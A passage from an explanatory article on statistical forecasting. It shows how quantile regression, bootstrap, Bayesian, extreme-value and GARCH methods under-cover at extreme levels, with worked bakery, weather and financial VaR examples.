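For τ = 0.9 and ten observations per parameter, coverage is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the forecast misses 14% of the time instead of 10%. For τ = 0.99 and 50 observations per parameter, coverage is 0.99 − 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.98, so the forecast misses about twice as often as it should. At high quantile levels, a model fitted to n observations produces, over n forecasts, the expected n(1 − τ) misses plus nearly half a miss for every parameter. With 1,000 observations and 20 parameters at τ = 0.99, that is about 20 misses instead of 10. The proportional increase in misses depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of observations beyond the quantile, which is only about ten in this example.

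Errors in the slopes and the intercept both affect coverage. Slope error makes the forecast too high for some values of the features and too low for others. With symmetric features these errors average out, but as with the spread, coverage still falls. The noise distribution function is concave in its upper tail, so a forecast that is too low loses more coverage than one that is too high by the same amount gains. Bai and colleagues prove that slope error always lowers coverage when τ exceeds 3/4, the features are symmetric and the noise has a single central peak. That result holds for any method of estimating the slopes, provided the error is small. Intercept error can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise.

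For τ = 0.99 and d/n = 0.02, their formulas show that with normal noise, slope error lowers coverage by 0.86 percentage points and intercept error lowers it by another 0.12. With noise from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, slope error lowers coverage by 1.28 points, but the intercept tends to be too high, which raises coverage by 0.30. The total loss is 0.98 points in both cases because the terms that depend on the shape of the noise cancel.

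The theorem assumes independent observations, normally distributed features, and noise with constant spread. It also holds τ fixed while n and d grow large together. Volatile time series violate the independence and constant-spread assumptions, and the fixed-τ assumption is less suitable when τ is very extreme. In simulations with 100 features, the simple formula was accurate for almost every ratio d/n at τ = 0.8, but only for small ratios at 0.9 and 0.95. The 0.99 example is therefore an extrapolation and probably slightly optimistic.

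On a real dataset of crime rates with 100 features and 1,599 training observations, the formula predicts 87.5% coverage at the nominal 90% level. Linear quantile regression achieved 88.6%, but a neural network with layers of 512 units covered only 63.1%. The same kind of network covered 87.7% on bike-sharing data with 18 features and 8,708 observations. In theory, a linear model with many more parameters than observations can fit every training observation exactly. If the noise is symmetric, its coverage on new data is then about 50%, whatever the nominal level.

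### Raising the level

If quantile regression at level τ covers less than τ, the forecaster can ask for a higher level. Write κ for d/n and τ′ for the level to request. Setting the predicted coverage equal to the target gives

τ′ − (τ′ − 1/2)κ = τ,

and solving for τ′ gives

τ′ = (τ − κ/2) / (1 − κ).

For τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the forecaster should request the 0.85/0.9, or 0.944, quantile. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) gives the formula's denominator as 1 − κ/2 instead of 1 − κ. This is presumably a misprint, because it yields 0.895 here, which is below the 0.9 level that the adjustment is supposed to raise.

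The corrected level exceeds 1 when κ is greater than 2(1 − τ), and no quantile has a level above 1. This happens with fewer than five observations per parameter for τ = 0.9, fewer than 50 for τ = 0.99, and fewer than 500 for τ = 0.999. A model with ten parameters needs more than 5,000 observations before the formula can correct the 0.999 quantile.

### Leave-one-out corrections

Gibbs and colleagues measure coverage instead of calculating it from the formula. They leave out one observation, fit the regression to the others, check whether the forecast covers the one left out, and repeat this for every observation. The share covered estimates coverage on new data without assuming a linear model or normal features. Done directly, this takes n regressions for every level the forecaster tries, but they found a way to get the answer from one regression.

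Solving a quantile regression also gives each observation a dual variable, which measures its pull on the fit. The dual variable equals τ for observations above the fitted surface and −(1 − τ) for those below. A fit with d slopes and an intercept usually passes exactly through d + 1 observations, whose dual variables lie between these two values. Apart from ties, a fit to all the other observations would miss an observation if its dual variable is positive and cover it if negative. The leave-one-out miss rate is therefore the fraction of observations with positive dual variables.

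The counting also explains the formula of Bai and colleagues. The dual variables must sum to zero, and when κ is small, those of the observations on the surface spread roughly evenly over their range. With 1,000 observations, 30 slopes and τ = 0.9, this puts about 85 observations above the surface and 30 on it. The fit misses only 8.5% of its own data, less than the nominal 10%. But about 27 of the 30 observations on the surface have positive dual variables, so they would also be missed if left out of the fit. The leave-one-out miss rate is therefore 11.2%, which matches the formula.

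If the forecaster raises the requested level towards 1, the fitted surface rises until no observations lie above it. It still passes through about d of them, though, and nearly all of those would be misses if left out of the fit, so the miss rate cannot fall much below d/n. This agrees with simulations by Gibbs and colleagues at τ = 0.9, where adjusting the level restored coverage up to d/n = 0.1 and every level under-covered beyond that. The limit is therefore about κ = 1 − τ, half of what the formula suggests. At the 0.99 level, this means at least about 100 observations per parameter.

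To get past this limit, the method adds a ridge penalty, which shrinks the slopes towards zero and makes them less erratic. For each penalty on a grid, it finds the level with the best leave-one-out coverage. Among the penalties that reach the target coverage, it keeps the one whose misses are least related to the features. A second method leaves the level unchanged, replaces the intercept with a chosen constant, and refits the slopes. Without the penalty, this second method failed once d/n reached about 0.3, because coverage stayed too low after refitting however large the constant was, so it needs the penalty too.

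The third method adds the future observation to the data with a guessed value and refits. Its quantile forecast is the largest guess whose dual variable stays below a threshold. An earlier version drew the threshold at random, which guarantees exact coverage for independent data from one distribution. But in a simulation with 200 observations and 40 features, the average forecast varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw. The new version fixes the threshold at the τ quantile of the training data's dual variables. It needs heavy computation for every forecast, while the other two methods need almost none once fitted.

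Gibbs and colleagues compared the methods at the nominal 90% level on crime rates (400 training observations, up to 99 features) and on how often readers shared news articles (200 observations, up to 55 features). All three methods reached 90% coverage, while ordinary quantile regression fell further below it as they added features. The level and constant methods gave the shortest intervals. The randomised version's median interval was up to twice as long as the level method's. The fixed threshold's misses were the least related to the features, but its intervals were wider.

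These results are for independent observations and quantiles no more extreme than 0.95. Time series are harder because when one day is left out, the days around it stay in the fit, and they may resemble it closely enough to make coverage look better than it will be. Forecasters of time series have more often used simulation.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap uses the fitted model to generate artificial data, so that the forecaster can watch estimation error happen. The calibration bootstrap, which Rudolf Beran proposed in 1990, finds the level that a plug-in forecast should have requested. Tian and colleagues describe the steps for an upper limit at level 1 − α:

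1. Generate an artificial sample of size n from the fitted model.
2. Estimate the parameters again from that sample.
3. Generate an artificial future observation from the original fitted model.
4. Record the level at which the re-estimated model places this observation.
5. Repeat many times and find the 1 − α quantile of the recorded levels.
6. Use that quantile as the level of the plug-in forecast from the real data.

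For the bakery's upper limit with 20 days of data, the adjusted level is about 0.9983. The plug-in quantile at that level reproduces the multiple of 2.93, so in this normal case the procedure recovers the exact t-based limit for the 0.995 quantile, apart from simulation noise. In other models the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n², compared with 1/n for the plug-in forecast, so doubling the data cuts it to about a quarter instead of a half. More extreme levels need more repetitions, because with 1,000 repetitions only five recorded levels lie beyond the 0.995 quantile.

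The second step, refitting the model, accounts for estimation error, but some bootstraps skip it. In *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, Parrella and Wu (2026) split a forecast error into the random shock and the estimation error, and point out that an interval built only from residuals treats the estimation error as zero. Refitting would fix this, but their forecaster combines standard volatility models with a neural network, so hundreds of refits would take a lot of computation. They instead simulate future paths from a single fit.

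In one simulation study of five-day volatility forecasts, nominal 95% plug-in intervals, which treat the estimated parameters as exact, covered between 84% and 94% of outcomes. The study used five forecasting methods and records of 250 or 500 days. Parameter error explains only part of the shortfall, because the data also had heavier tails than the normal shocks used to simulate the paths. Drawing the shocks from the model's residuals instead raised coverage in all eight settings tested. An interval that "uses the bootstrap" is still a plug-in interval if the procedure does not estimate the model again on each artificial series, so forecasters should check for that step.

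### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which describes the parameter values that are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The forecast averages the model's forecasts over all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability. For the bakery, this gives a mixture of normal distributions with different means and spreads, which has heavier tails than any one of them. With a standard prior that favours no particular mean or scale, the resulting prediction interval is exactly the t-based interval.

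Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, tested this approach on Holt-Winters smoothing, a common forecasting method that tracks a level, a trend and seasonal factors. They simulated series from the method's own model, so the model's form was correct. For each Bayesian interval, they drew 1,000 sets of smoothing parameters and error variances from an approximate posterior and simulated future values from each set. They reported coverage divided by the nominal level.

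For quarterly series, 99% plug-in intervals missed the actual value about 14% of the time and Bayesian ones about 5%, averaged over records of 16, 36 and 72 quarters and horizons of up to eight quarters. Actual coverage was thus 87% of the nominal level for plug-in intervals and 96% for Bayesian ones. Averaged over the study's three nominal levels (90%, 95% and 99%), this ratio was 68% for plug-in intervals and 89% for Bayesian ones with 16 quarters of data, and 92% and 95% with 72 quarters.

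Even the Bayesian 99% intervals missed about five times as often as they should. One likely reason is that they allowed for error in the smoothing parameters and the variance but treated the starting level, trend and seasonal factors as known. The forecaster had estimated those starting values from the first three years of a record that was sometimes only four years long.

A small error in the estimated tail moves an extreme quantile a long way. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) simulated 50-year records with about ten observations a year and forecast the largest value over periods from 100 to 100,000 years. The plug-in forecast distribution was too narrow, so too many of the simulated outcomes fell in its lowest and highest tenths. Bayesian forecasts came much closer to the correct spread, although some departures remained.

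With so little data in the tail, the prior affects the prediction. In *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) therefore choose the prior so that events forecast with a given probability happen about that often. The Bayesian interval is then judged by its coverage, like any other interval, but the forecaster still has to choose the right family of distributions for the tail.

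## Tail shape and the shortage of extreme observations

A longer record reduces the errors in a model's estimated parameters, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about the tail's shape. At extreme quantile levels, the record may also contain too few large values to reveal the mistake.

### A tail that is too thin

Suppose the bakery's forecast errors follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The forecaster knows their mean and standard deviation exactly, but builds the intervals with multiples of the standard deviation that are correct for a normal distribution. The table shows how often these intervals miss and which multiples would have been correct.

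| Nominal level | Normal multiple | Nominal miss rate | Actual miss rate | Ratio | Correct multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 20% | 14.4% | 0.7 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 10% | 8.1% | 0.8 | 1.51 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 5% | 5.0% | 1.0 | 1.96 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 1% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 3.26 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 0.1% | 0.96% | 9.6 | 6.09 |

Compared with a normal distribution of the same variance, a heavy-tailed one has more values near the centre, more very far out, and fewer in between. Normal 80% and 90% intervals are therefore too wide, and 99% and 99.9% intervals are too narrow. For this distribution, the 95% interval happens to be about the right width, so a forecaster could check it on a million days and find nothing wrong. The 99.9% interval, however, extends only 66 loaves either side of the forecast when it should extend 122, and it misses ten times too often.

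The forecaster could switch to a t distribution, but then has to choose its degrees of freedom, and the observations that bear most on that choice are the rare ones in the tail. (Heavy tails can also arise from volatility that changes over time, which calls for a different remedy.)

### Reading the quantile off the record

A forecaster can also take the quantile directly from past observations, without assuming a tail shape. Suppose the forecaster sorts n past values and uses the k-th smallest as an upper limit for the next one. If the values are independent and come from one distribution, the next value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, as with the 90 out-of-sample errors earlier. The limit's expected coverage is therefore k/(n + 1).

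Estimating the 0.99 quantile by the 99th smallest of 100 observations gives an expected coverage of 99/101, or 98.0%, so the estimate misses about 2% of the time, twice the nominal rate. Using the kth smallest of n observations, with k = (n + 1)τ, removes this bias, but for τ = 0.99 it requires at least 99 observations, and with exactly 99 the estimate is the largest one. For τ = 0.999 it requires at least 999. With a year of 250 trading days, even the largest loss has an expected miss rate of 0.4%, four times the nominal 0.1%.

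Expected coverage is an average over all the records the forecaster might have had. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that coverage for any one record follows a beta distribution, which is wide at extreme levels. If the limit is the largest of 99 values, the average miss rate is exactly 1%, but about one record in seven gives a limit with a true miss rate above 2%, and one in twenty gives a rate above 3%. The miss rate varies this much because the limit depends on a single observation, and some records contain no very large one.

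In *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, Pasche and Engelke (2022) estimated quantiles from samples of 1,000 observations and averaged the results over 100 samples. Beyond the 0.999 level, the estimates fell clearly below the true quantiles, because an empirical estimate cannot exceed the largest observation in its sample.

### Long memory and heavy tails together

A series of dependent observations holds less information than its length suggests. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, simulated series of 260 observations and forecast the average of the next 20 to 130 values. They started from a method that Zhou and colleagues had tested on 6,000 observations. It averages every run of consecutive past values as long as the horizon and uses the quantiles of those averages as the interval's limits.

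The simulated series differed in their memory and in how heavy-tailed their shocks were. In the short-memory series, the effect of a shock faded quickly, while in the long-memory series it faded so slowly that shocks from the distant past still mattered. The light-tailed shocks came from a mixture of normal distributions, and the heavy-tailed shocks came from a distribution with infinite variance. The table gives coverage over 10,000 trials for nominal 90% intervals.

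| Series | Original method, 20 ahead | Original method, 130 ahead | Adjusted method, 20 ahead | Adjusted method, 130 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short memory, light tail | 85.3% | 48.0% | 85.8% | 78.1% |
| Short memory, heavy tail | 84.4% | 44.5% | 84.6% | 71.5% |
| Long memory, light tail | 80.9% | 37.3% | 80.6% | 57.6% |
| Long memory, heavy tail | 80.6% | 33.6% | 81.0% | 54.2% |

Coverage drops sharply at the long horizon because 260 observations contain only two separate stretches of 130. The method uses 131 overlapping averages, but they lie close together because they share most of their data. In the worst case, the typical interval was about a fifth of the correct width. The adjusted method builds artificial series from randomly chosen blocks of the record and smooths the estimated quantiles. This recovers much of the lost coverage when the series has short memory, but much less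 when it has long memory.

In these simulations, long memory reduced coverage more than heavy tails did. The nominal level of 90% is not extreme, and the shortage of observations comes from the long forecast horizon. The ratio of actual to nominal miss rates still grows with the nominal level, as it does elsewhere. For the series with both long memory and heavy tails, the original 90% intervals missed 6.6 times as often as they should at the longest horizon, and the 67% intervals missed 2.3 times as often.

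### Extrapolating with the generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory offers a middle way between assuming the whole distribution and assuming nothing. The forecaster picks a threshold u, high enough to be in the tail but low enough for a fair number of observations to lie above it. For most familiar distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution, so that

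P(Y > y, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess over the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. A positive shape means a heavy tail, zero means a light tail like that of the normal or exponential distribution, and a negative shape means the tail ends at a finite maximum (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*). Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a shape of 1/4.

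If a share p of all values lies above u, solving for the quantile at a level τ above 1 − p gives

q(τ) = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1].

When the shape is zero, this becomes u + σ × ln(p/(1 − τ)).

Suppose a share p = 5% of values lie above the threshold u = 3, and the tail has scale 1 and shape 0.2. For the τ = 0.999 quantile, p/(1 − τ) is 0.05/0.001 = 50, and 50^0.2 is 2.187, so the quantile is 3 + 5 × 1.187, or about 8.9. A forecaster who assumes a shape of zero gets 3 + ln 50, or about 6.9. The true probability of exceeding 6.9 is 0.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 3.91)^(−5), or 0.28%, against the nominal 0.1%. As the table shows, the error from assuming the wrong shape depends on how far the quantile is beyond the threshold.

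| Quantile level | True quantile | Quantile if shape is taken as 0 | True miss rate of that forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 1.24% | 1.2 |
| 0.999 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 0.28% | 2.8 |
| 0.9999 | 15.3 | 9.2 | 0.088% | 8.8 |

The tail shape is hard to estimate precisely from a small number of extreme values. For a large sample, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of values above the threshold, where ξ is the true shape. If ξ is 0.2, a record of 1,000 observations, with 50 values above its 0.95 quantile, gives a standard error of 0.17, so an estimate of zero would not be unusual. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 580 values above the threshold. At the 0.95 quantile, that means more than 11,000 observations, or about 46 years of daily trading data.

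### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold gives more observations and a steadier estimate, but the generalized Pareto distribution is accurate only far enough into the tail. *Perturbation-based Inference for Extreme Value Index* (2025) requires the number of tail observations to be much smaller than the sample size n. When the threshold is too low, a bias remains in the estimate, and the distribution may not fit the excesses.

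Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, give a formula for the shape that best describes the tail at a finite threshold. For the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the formula gives 0.11 at the 0.95 quantile and 0.20 at the 0.99 quantile, while the limiting shape is 0.25. A forecaster with 1,000 observations can therefore fit the 50 values above the 0.95 quantile, where the tail still looks too thin, or the ten above the 0.99 quantile, where it looks nearly right but the standard error of the shape is almost 0.4.

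No formula determines the best threshold. Pasche and Engelke explain that it cannot be tuned in the usual way, by comparing fitting losses, because each threshold selects a different set of observations. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above u, it also holds, with the same shape, above any higher threshold. In the worked example, 2.0% of values lie above 4, the scale there is 1.2, and the quantile formula again gives 8.9 for the 0.999 quantile. A forecaster can therefore fit the tail at a series of thresholds and take the lowest one beyond which the estimated shape stays roughly constant. In small samples, deciding what counts as roughly constant takes considerable judgement.

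### Why the estimates still tend to be too low

Even when the generalized Pareto distribution is exactly right, small samples lead to underestimates of extreme quantiles. Belzile and Davison ran 13,000 simulations with samples of 20 to 50 excesses and found that the estimated shape was too low more often than not, and sometimes far too low. The estimated scale tends to be too high, which only partly compensates. Any finite threshold adds to the problem when the tail grows heavier further out, as the t distribution's does.

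A third cause of under-coverage remains even if the estimates are right on average. In the worked example, suppose the scale is known and the estimated shape is 0.03 half the time and 0.37 the other half, one standard error either side of 0.2. The forecast of the 0.999 quantile is then 7.2 or 11.8, and the true miss rate is 0.24% or 0.03%. The average miss rate is about 0.14%, above the intended 0.1%, because the low forecast adds more misses than the high forecast removes. Errors in the spread of a normal distribution have the same effect, but an uncertain shape makes it worse.

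Jewson and colleagues measured the total effect for yearly maxima. The matching model for these is the generalized extreme value distribution, which has the same shape parameter plus a location and a scale. The team simulated 50-year records, fitted the distribution to each by maximum likelihood, and calculated how often new values would exceed the fitted levels. The estimated levels had only a small bias on average, but new values exceeded them far too often.

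| Nominal frequency | Excess ratio, normal distribution | Excess ratio, generalized extreme value distribution | Actual frequency, generalized extreme value distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 1.24 | 1.38 | Once in 36 years |
| Once in 100 years | 1.35 | 1.69 | Once in 59 years |
| Once in 150 years | 1.42 | 1.97 | Once in 76 years |
| Once in 200 years | 1.48 | 2.24 | Once in 89 years |

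In each row the fitted distribution was of the correct type. The difference between the two ratio columns comes largely from estimating the shape. This effect can be very large with shorter records. According to *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025), fitting ten yearly maxima with a true shape of 0.3 produces "once in 500 years" levels that new values exceed about once in 15 to 20 years.

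If the estimated shape is negative, the fitted distribution has a maximum, and the forecaster in effect treats anything above it as impossible. In about half of such fits, this maximum is below the true one. In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America broke all previous records. Zeder (2023) recounts in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* that estimates based on data up to the previous year had suggested such temperatures could not occur in the current climate.

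The remedies make forecasts more cautious to allow for uncertainty about the tail. Jewson and colleagues' Bayesian method, whose prior treats all values of the shape as equally plausible, was almost exactly right with 100 yearly maxima but less accurate with 25. A forecaster can also replace the estimated quantile with the upper end of its confidence interval, as Pasche and colleagues do in conformal prediction. In their simulations with heavy-tailed errors, the estimated quantile alone gave too little coverage at the highest levels when there were few errors to fit.

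A confidence interval for an extreme quantile should be asymmetric, because the data rule out small values much more firmly than large ones. A symmetric interval would not extend far enough above the estimate. For daily rainfall at Maiquetía in Venezuela, Belzile and Davison estimated the median of the largest daily total in 50 years at 148 mm, with a 95% confidence interval from 109 to 247 mm.

### Extreme quantile regression

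The methods above treat the tail as the same every day, but the risk of a flood tomorrow depends on today's rain, and a bakery's risk of running out depends on the weather and the calendar. Ordinary quantile regression can account for these variables, but at extreme levels it fails for the same reason as the empirical quantile: hardly any observations lie above the fitted surface.

Extreme quantile regression combines the two approaches. In the version that Pasche and Engelke use, the forecaster

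1. fits an ordinary quantile regression at a moderate level, such as 0.90, to get a threshold that moves with conditions;
2. collects the excesses over that moving threshold;
3. fits a generalized Pareto distribution to them, with a scale, and sometimes a shape, that depends on the same variables;
4. puts the threshold, scale and shape for tomorrow's conditions into the quantile formula.

Pasche and Engelke model the scale and shape with a neural network that takes the recent history of the series as input. The threshold forecasts used for fitting must be made on data that was not used to fit the first model, since residuals from its own fitting data would be too small here as well. Other versions use linear models, random forests or gradient boosting.

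*Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression* (2026) groups methods by what they assume about the tail. Some assume nothing and apply quantile regression directly. Others pool observations made under similar conditions or make partial assumptions about how the tail behaves, and the most structured ones assume a full extreme value distribution. Stronger assumptions give steadier estimates if they are true. Weissman's formula, a popular shortcut for heavy tails, omits the scale and multiplies the threshold by (p/(1 − τ))^ξ. In the worked example it gives 6.6 instead of 8.9, and a true miss rate of 0.34%, because the tail does not yet follow a pure power law at the threshold.

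The flood that the river Aare caused in Bern in August 2005 illustrates the gain. Pasche and Engelke fitted their model to data from 1930 to 1958 and used earlier rainfall and river flow to make a forecast for each day. On 21 August, the day before the river first passed its fixed 100-year level, the model's estimated probability of passing it the next day was 920 times the usual value, whereas a fixed quantile would have given no warning.

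Better adaptation to conditions does not guarantee coverage. When Pasche and colleagues tested the same type of network in simulations, its quantile forecasts were accurate by squared error but still under-covered at levels of 0.999 and beyond. On 38 years of Aare data, several extreme quantile regression models under-covered at most levels, while the coverage of the best ones varied around the target. At the 0.9999 level, a model with correct coverage would be expected to have only 1.4 misses in the test period, so the data provide very little evidence of either under-coverage or over-coverage at that level.

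### Is the assumption any better than the data it replaces?

Engelke and colleagues acknowledge that regions without data contain no information, so any guarantee about extrapolation into them needs an additional assumption. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* uses a simulated atmosphere that could supply as many yearly maxima as needed. With 50 or 100 maxima, the uncertainty in the tail shape was many times larger than the estimate itself, and with 1,000 it was still 21% of the estimate. The paper advises against relying on a record of n years to estimate levels that recur less often than once in n years.

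The theory may also not apply to a given series. For weather data, Jewson and colleagues list several reasons, including seasons, trends that the model gets wrong, and slow natural cycles, all of which mean that the yearly maxima do not come from one fixed distribution. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan state of Vargas, and an estimated 30,000 people died. Belzile and Davison cite an earlier analysis in which a model fitted to the yearly maxima up to 1998 implied that such an event would happen about once in 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates.

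A forecaster who needs a finite 99.9% limit from 250 observations must assume something about the tail. A normal interval also extrapolates, since it assumes a thin tail and estimates the spread mostly from ordinary days. For the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a normal forecast of the 0.999 quantile has a true miss rate of 0.60%, against a target of 0.1%. A generalized Pareto forecast from the 0.95 quantile has a miss rate of about 0.15%, even with a shape parameter of 0.11, which holds just above the threshold and is less than half the limiting value. Both tail assumptions are wrong, but the second leads to a much smaller error. In a real sample, estimation error would reduce that advantage somewhat.

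The choice of distribution may also matter less than how the forecaster handles uncertainty about its parameters. Jewson and colleagues used 122 years of yearly maximum temperatures from De Bilt in the Netherlands to estimate how often a heatwave like that of 2018 would occur in the climate of 2022. With parameter uncertainty included, three different distributions gave once in 34, 44 and 52 years. The 34-year figure came from the generalized extreme value distribution, which gave once in 90 years with plug-in estimates.

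Extrapolation therefore becomes gradually less reliable with distance from the data. For records of 50 yearly maxima, the reference charts show that nominal 50-year levels are actually exceeded once in 32 to 40 years, depending on the tail shape, and nominal 500-year levels once in 87 to 220 years. A water authority can use such results to choose a design level. Under the conditions that Jewson and colleagues simulated, a dyke meant to hold for about 90 years on average has to be built to the fitted 200-year level.

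## Changing volatility

A mix of ordinary days and a few turbulent ones can produce as many extreme values as a single heavy-tailed distribution. In that case, no single interval width suits both kinds of day.

### A series with two spreads

Suppose the bakery's demand is normally distributed every day, with a standard deviation of 10 loaves on 90% of days and 30 on the other 10%. The overall variance is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 900 = 180, so the overall standard deviation is 13.4 loaves. A forecaster who ignores the difference multiplies 13.4 by the normal quantiles and gets an interval of the same width every day.

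| Nominal level | Interval, ± loaves | Misses on calm days | Misses on turbulent days | Misses overall | Ratio to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 | 8.6% | 57% | 13.4% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 26 | 0.9% | 38% | 4.6% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 35 | 0.05% | 25% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 44 | 0.001% | 14% | 1.4% | 14 |

The 80% interval is too wide, the 95% interval looks about right, and the 99% interval misses two and a half times as often as it should. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom gave the same pattern. Demand on each day is normal, but the spread differs between days, so the distribution over all days has a heavy tail. About one value in 136 is more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with one in 16,000 for a normal distribution.

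The overall rates also don't show when the misses occur. The 99% interval misses on a quarter of turbulent days, and 98% of its misses occur on those days. The 95% interval misses on 38% of turbulent days, even though it would pass most checks of average coverage.

As in the earlier example of calm and turbulent weeks, widening the fixed interval corrects only its average coverage. An interval of ±49 loaves misses 1% of the time overall but 10% of the time on turbulent days. The earlier remedy of using a separate width for each kind of day, here ±26 on calm days and ±77 on turbulent ones, also gives a narrower interval on average, at ±31.

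This remedy works only if the forecaster can tell which kind of day is coming. If turbulent days arrived unpredictably, nobody could do better than ±49. That interval would have correct conditional coverage, which depends only on what the forecaster could know in advance. In most volatile series, however, turbulent days come in runs, so recent movements help predict tomorrow's spread.

### Historical simulation

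Many banks use historical simulation, a method that makes almost no use of those runs. The bank works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 250 trading days, sorts the results, and reads the VaR off the largest losses. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, call historical simulation the industry standard for one-day forecasts.

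The method assumes no particular distribution and accounts for changes in the portfolio, but it gives every day in the window the same weight. *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* (McNeil and Frey, 1999) describes the resulting dilemma, in which short records give very uncertain extreme quantiles and long ones mix calm and turbulent periods.

The limit adjusts slowly when volatility jumps. Suppose daily results are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the bank uses the third-largest loss in 250 days, roughly 2.3, as its 99% VaR. Then the standard deviation triples overnight. Losses now exceed the limit on about 22% of days, but each such loss raises the limit only to the next-largest loss on record. After about three of them, or three weeks of trading, only losses since the jump determine the limit. After 50 days, the limit is roughly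 the third-largest loss since the jump. By the ranking argument used earlier for empirical quantiles, the next loss exceeds it with probability 3/51, or about 6%.

When the turbulence ends, the large losses stay in the window for almost a year and keep the limit far too high. Months without misses then offset the earlier cluster of misses in the average miss rate. A large gain is also a sign of turbulence, but it does not raise the loss limit.

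### GARCH

The standard model for volatility that comes in runs is GARCH, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. It updates the variance every day:

tomorrow's variance = a + b × (today's movement)² + c × today's variance.

A movement is the difference between the observation and its forecast mean. The simulated asset from Gneiting's paper follows this rule with a = 0.05, b = 0.20 and c = 0.75. If b + c is below 1, the variance keeps returning to a long-run average of a/(1 − b − c), which is 1 here.

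The table continues the earlier example, in which a movement of size 3 occurs on a day when the variance is 1. Every later movement has size 1.

| Day | Variance | Standard deviation | 99% interval | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | ± 2.58 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.61 | ± 4.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.48 | ± 3.82 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.38 | ± 3.55 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.29 | ± 3.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.23 | ± 3.16 | 1 |

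From day 1, the excess variance shrinks by a quarter each day because the later movements are small for a series with such high variance. On average, the excess shrinks by only 5% a day and takes about 14 days to halve, because high variance tends to produce further large movements, which keep it high.

### Heavy-tailed and resampled errors

A GARCH interval still requires choosing a multiple of the forecast standard deviation. Dividing each past movement by the standard deviation forecast for that day gives a standardized error. In financial data, these errors usually have heavier tails than a normal distribution, because the model captures only part of the heavy tail in the movements. The normal multiple is therefore usually too small for extreme quantiles.

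One remedy is to replace the normal distribution with a t distribution and estimate its degrees of freedom. Another is to use the past standardized errors directly, which is called filtered historical simulation. The forecaster takes the 0.99 quantile of the past standardized losses and multiplies it by tomorrow's forecast standard deviation. If that forecast is 1.61, a past loss of 3 on a day with a standard deviation of 1 counts as 4.8, while a past loss of 6 on a day with a standard deviation of 3 counts as 3.2. Barone-Adesi, Bourgoin and Giannopoulos proposed a version of this method in 1998, using 13 years of daily data. McNeil and Frey think it may work well with that much data, but that with less data an extreme-value tail would estimate the extremes better.

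McNeil and Frey use such a tail in a two-step method, which they repeat for every forecast:

1. Fit a GARCH model to the last 1,000 days and forecast tomorrow's mean and standard deviation.
2. Calculate the 1,000 standardized errors, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the 100 largest losses among them, and read off the required quantile.

The forecast is the mean plus the standard deviation times the quantile of the standardized errors. Fitting the tail to standardized errors also helps because the theory behind the fit is clearest for independent observations, and standardized errors are much closer to independent than raw returns.

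Their example is a 1,000-day stretch of the Standard & Poor's index that includes the crash of October 1987. The 0.99 quantile estimated from the fitted tail is 2.93 for standardized losses and 2.34 for gains, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. Because a t distribution is symmetric, it underestimated the losses and overestimated the gains in this stretch.

McNeil and Frey tested the method on two stock indices, BMW shares, the dollar–sterling exchange rate and the price of gold. The table shows the total misses across all five series, from about 24,400 one-day loss forecasts.

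| Quantile level | Expected misses | GARCH, normal errors | GARCH, t errors | GARCH, extreme-value tail | Extreme-value tail, no volatility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,220 | 1,123 | 1,256 | 1,191 | 1,206 |
| 0.99 | 243 | 363 | 260 | 236 | 260 |
| 0.995 | 122 | 238 | 136 | 135 | 149 |

Under GARCH with normal errors, misses were slightly less frequent than expected at the 0.95 level but almost twice as frequent as expected at 0.995. So modeling volatility alone did not fix under-coverage in the tails. Replacing the normal errors with a t distribution or an extreme-value tail removed most of the excess misses, and the t distribution did nearly as well as the extreme-value tail.

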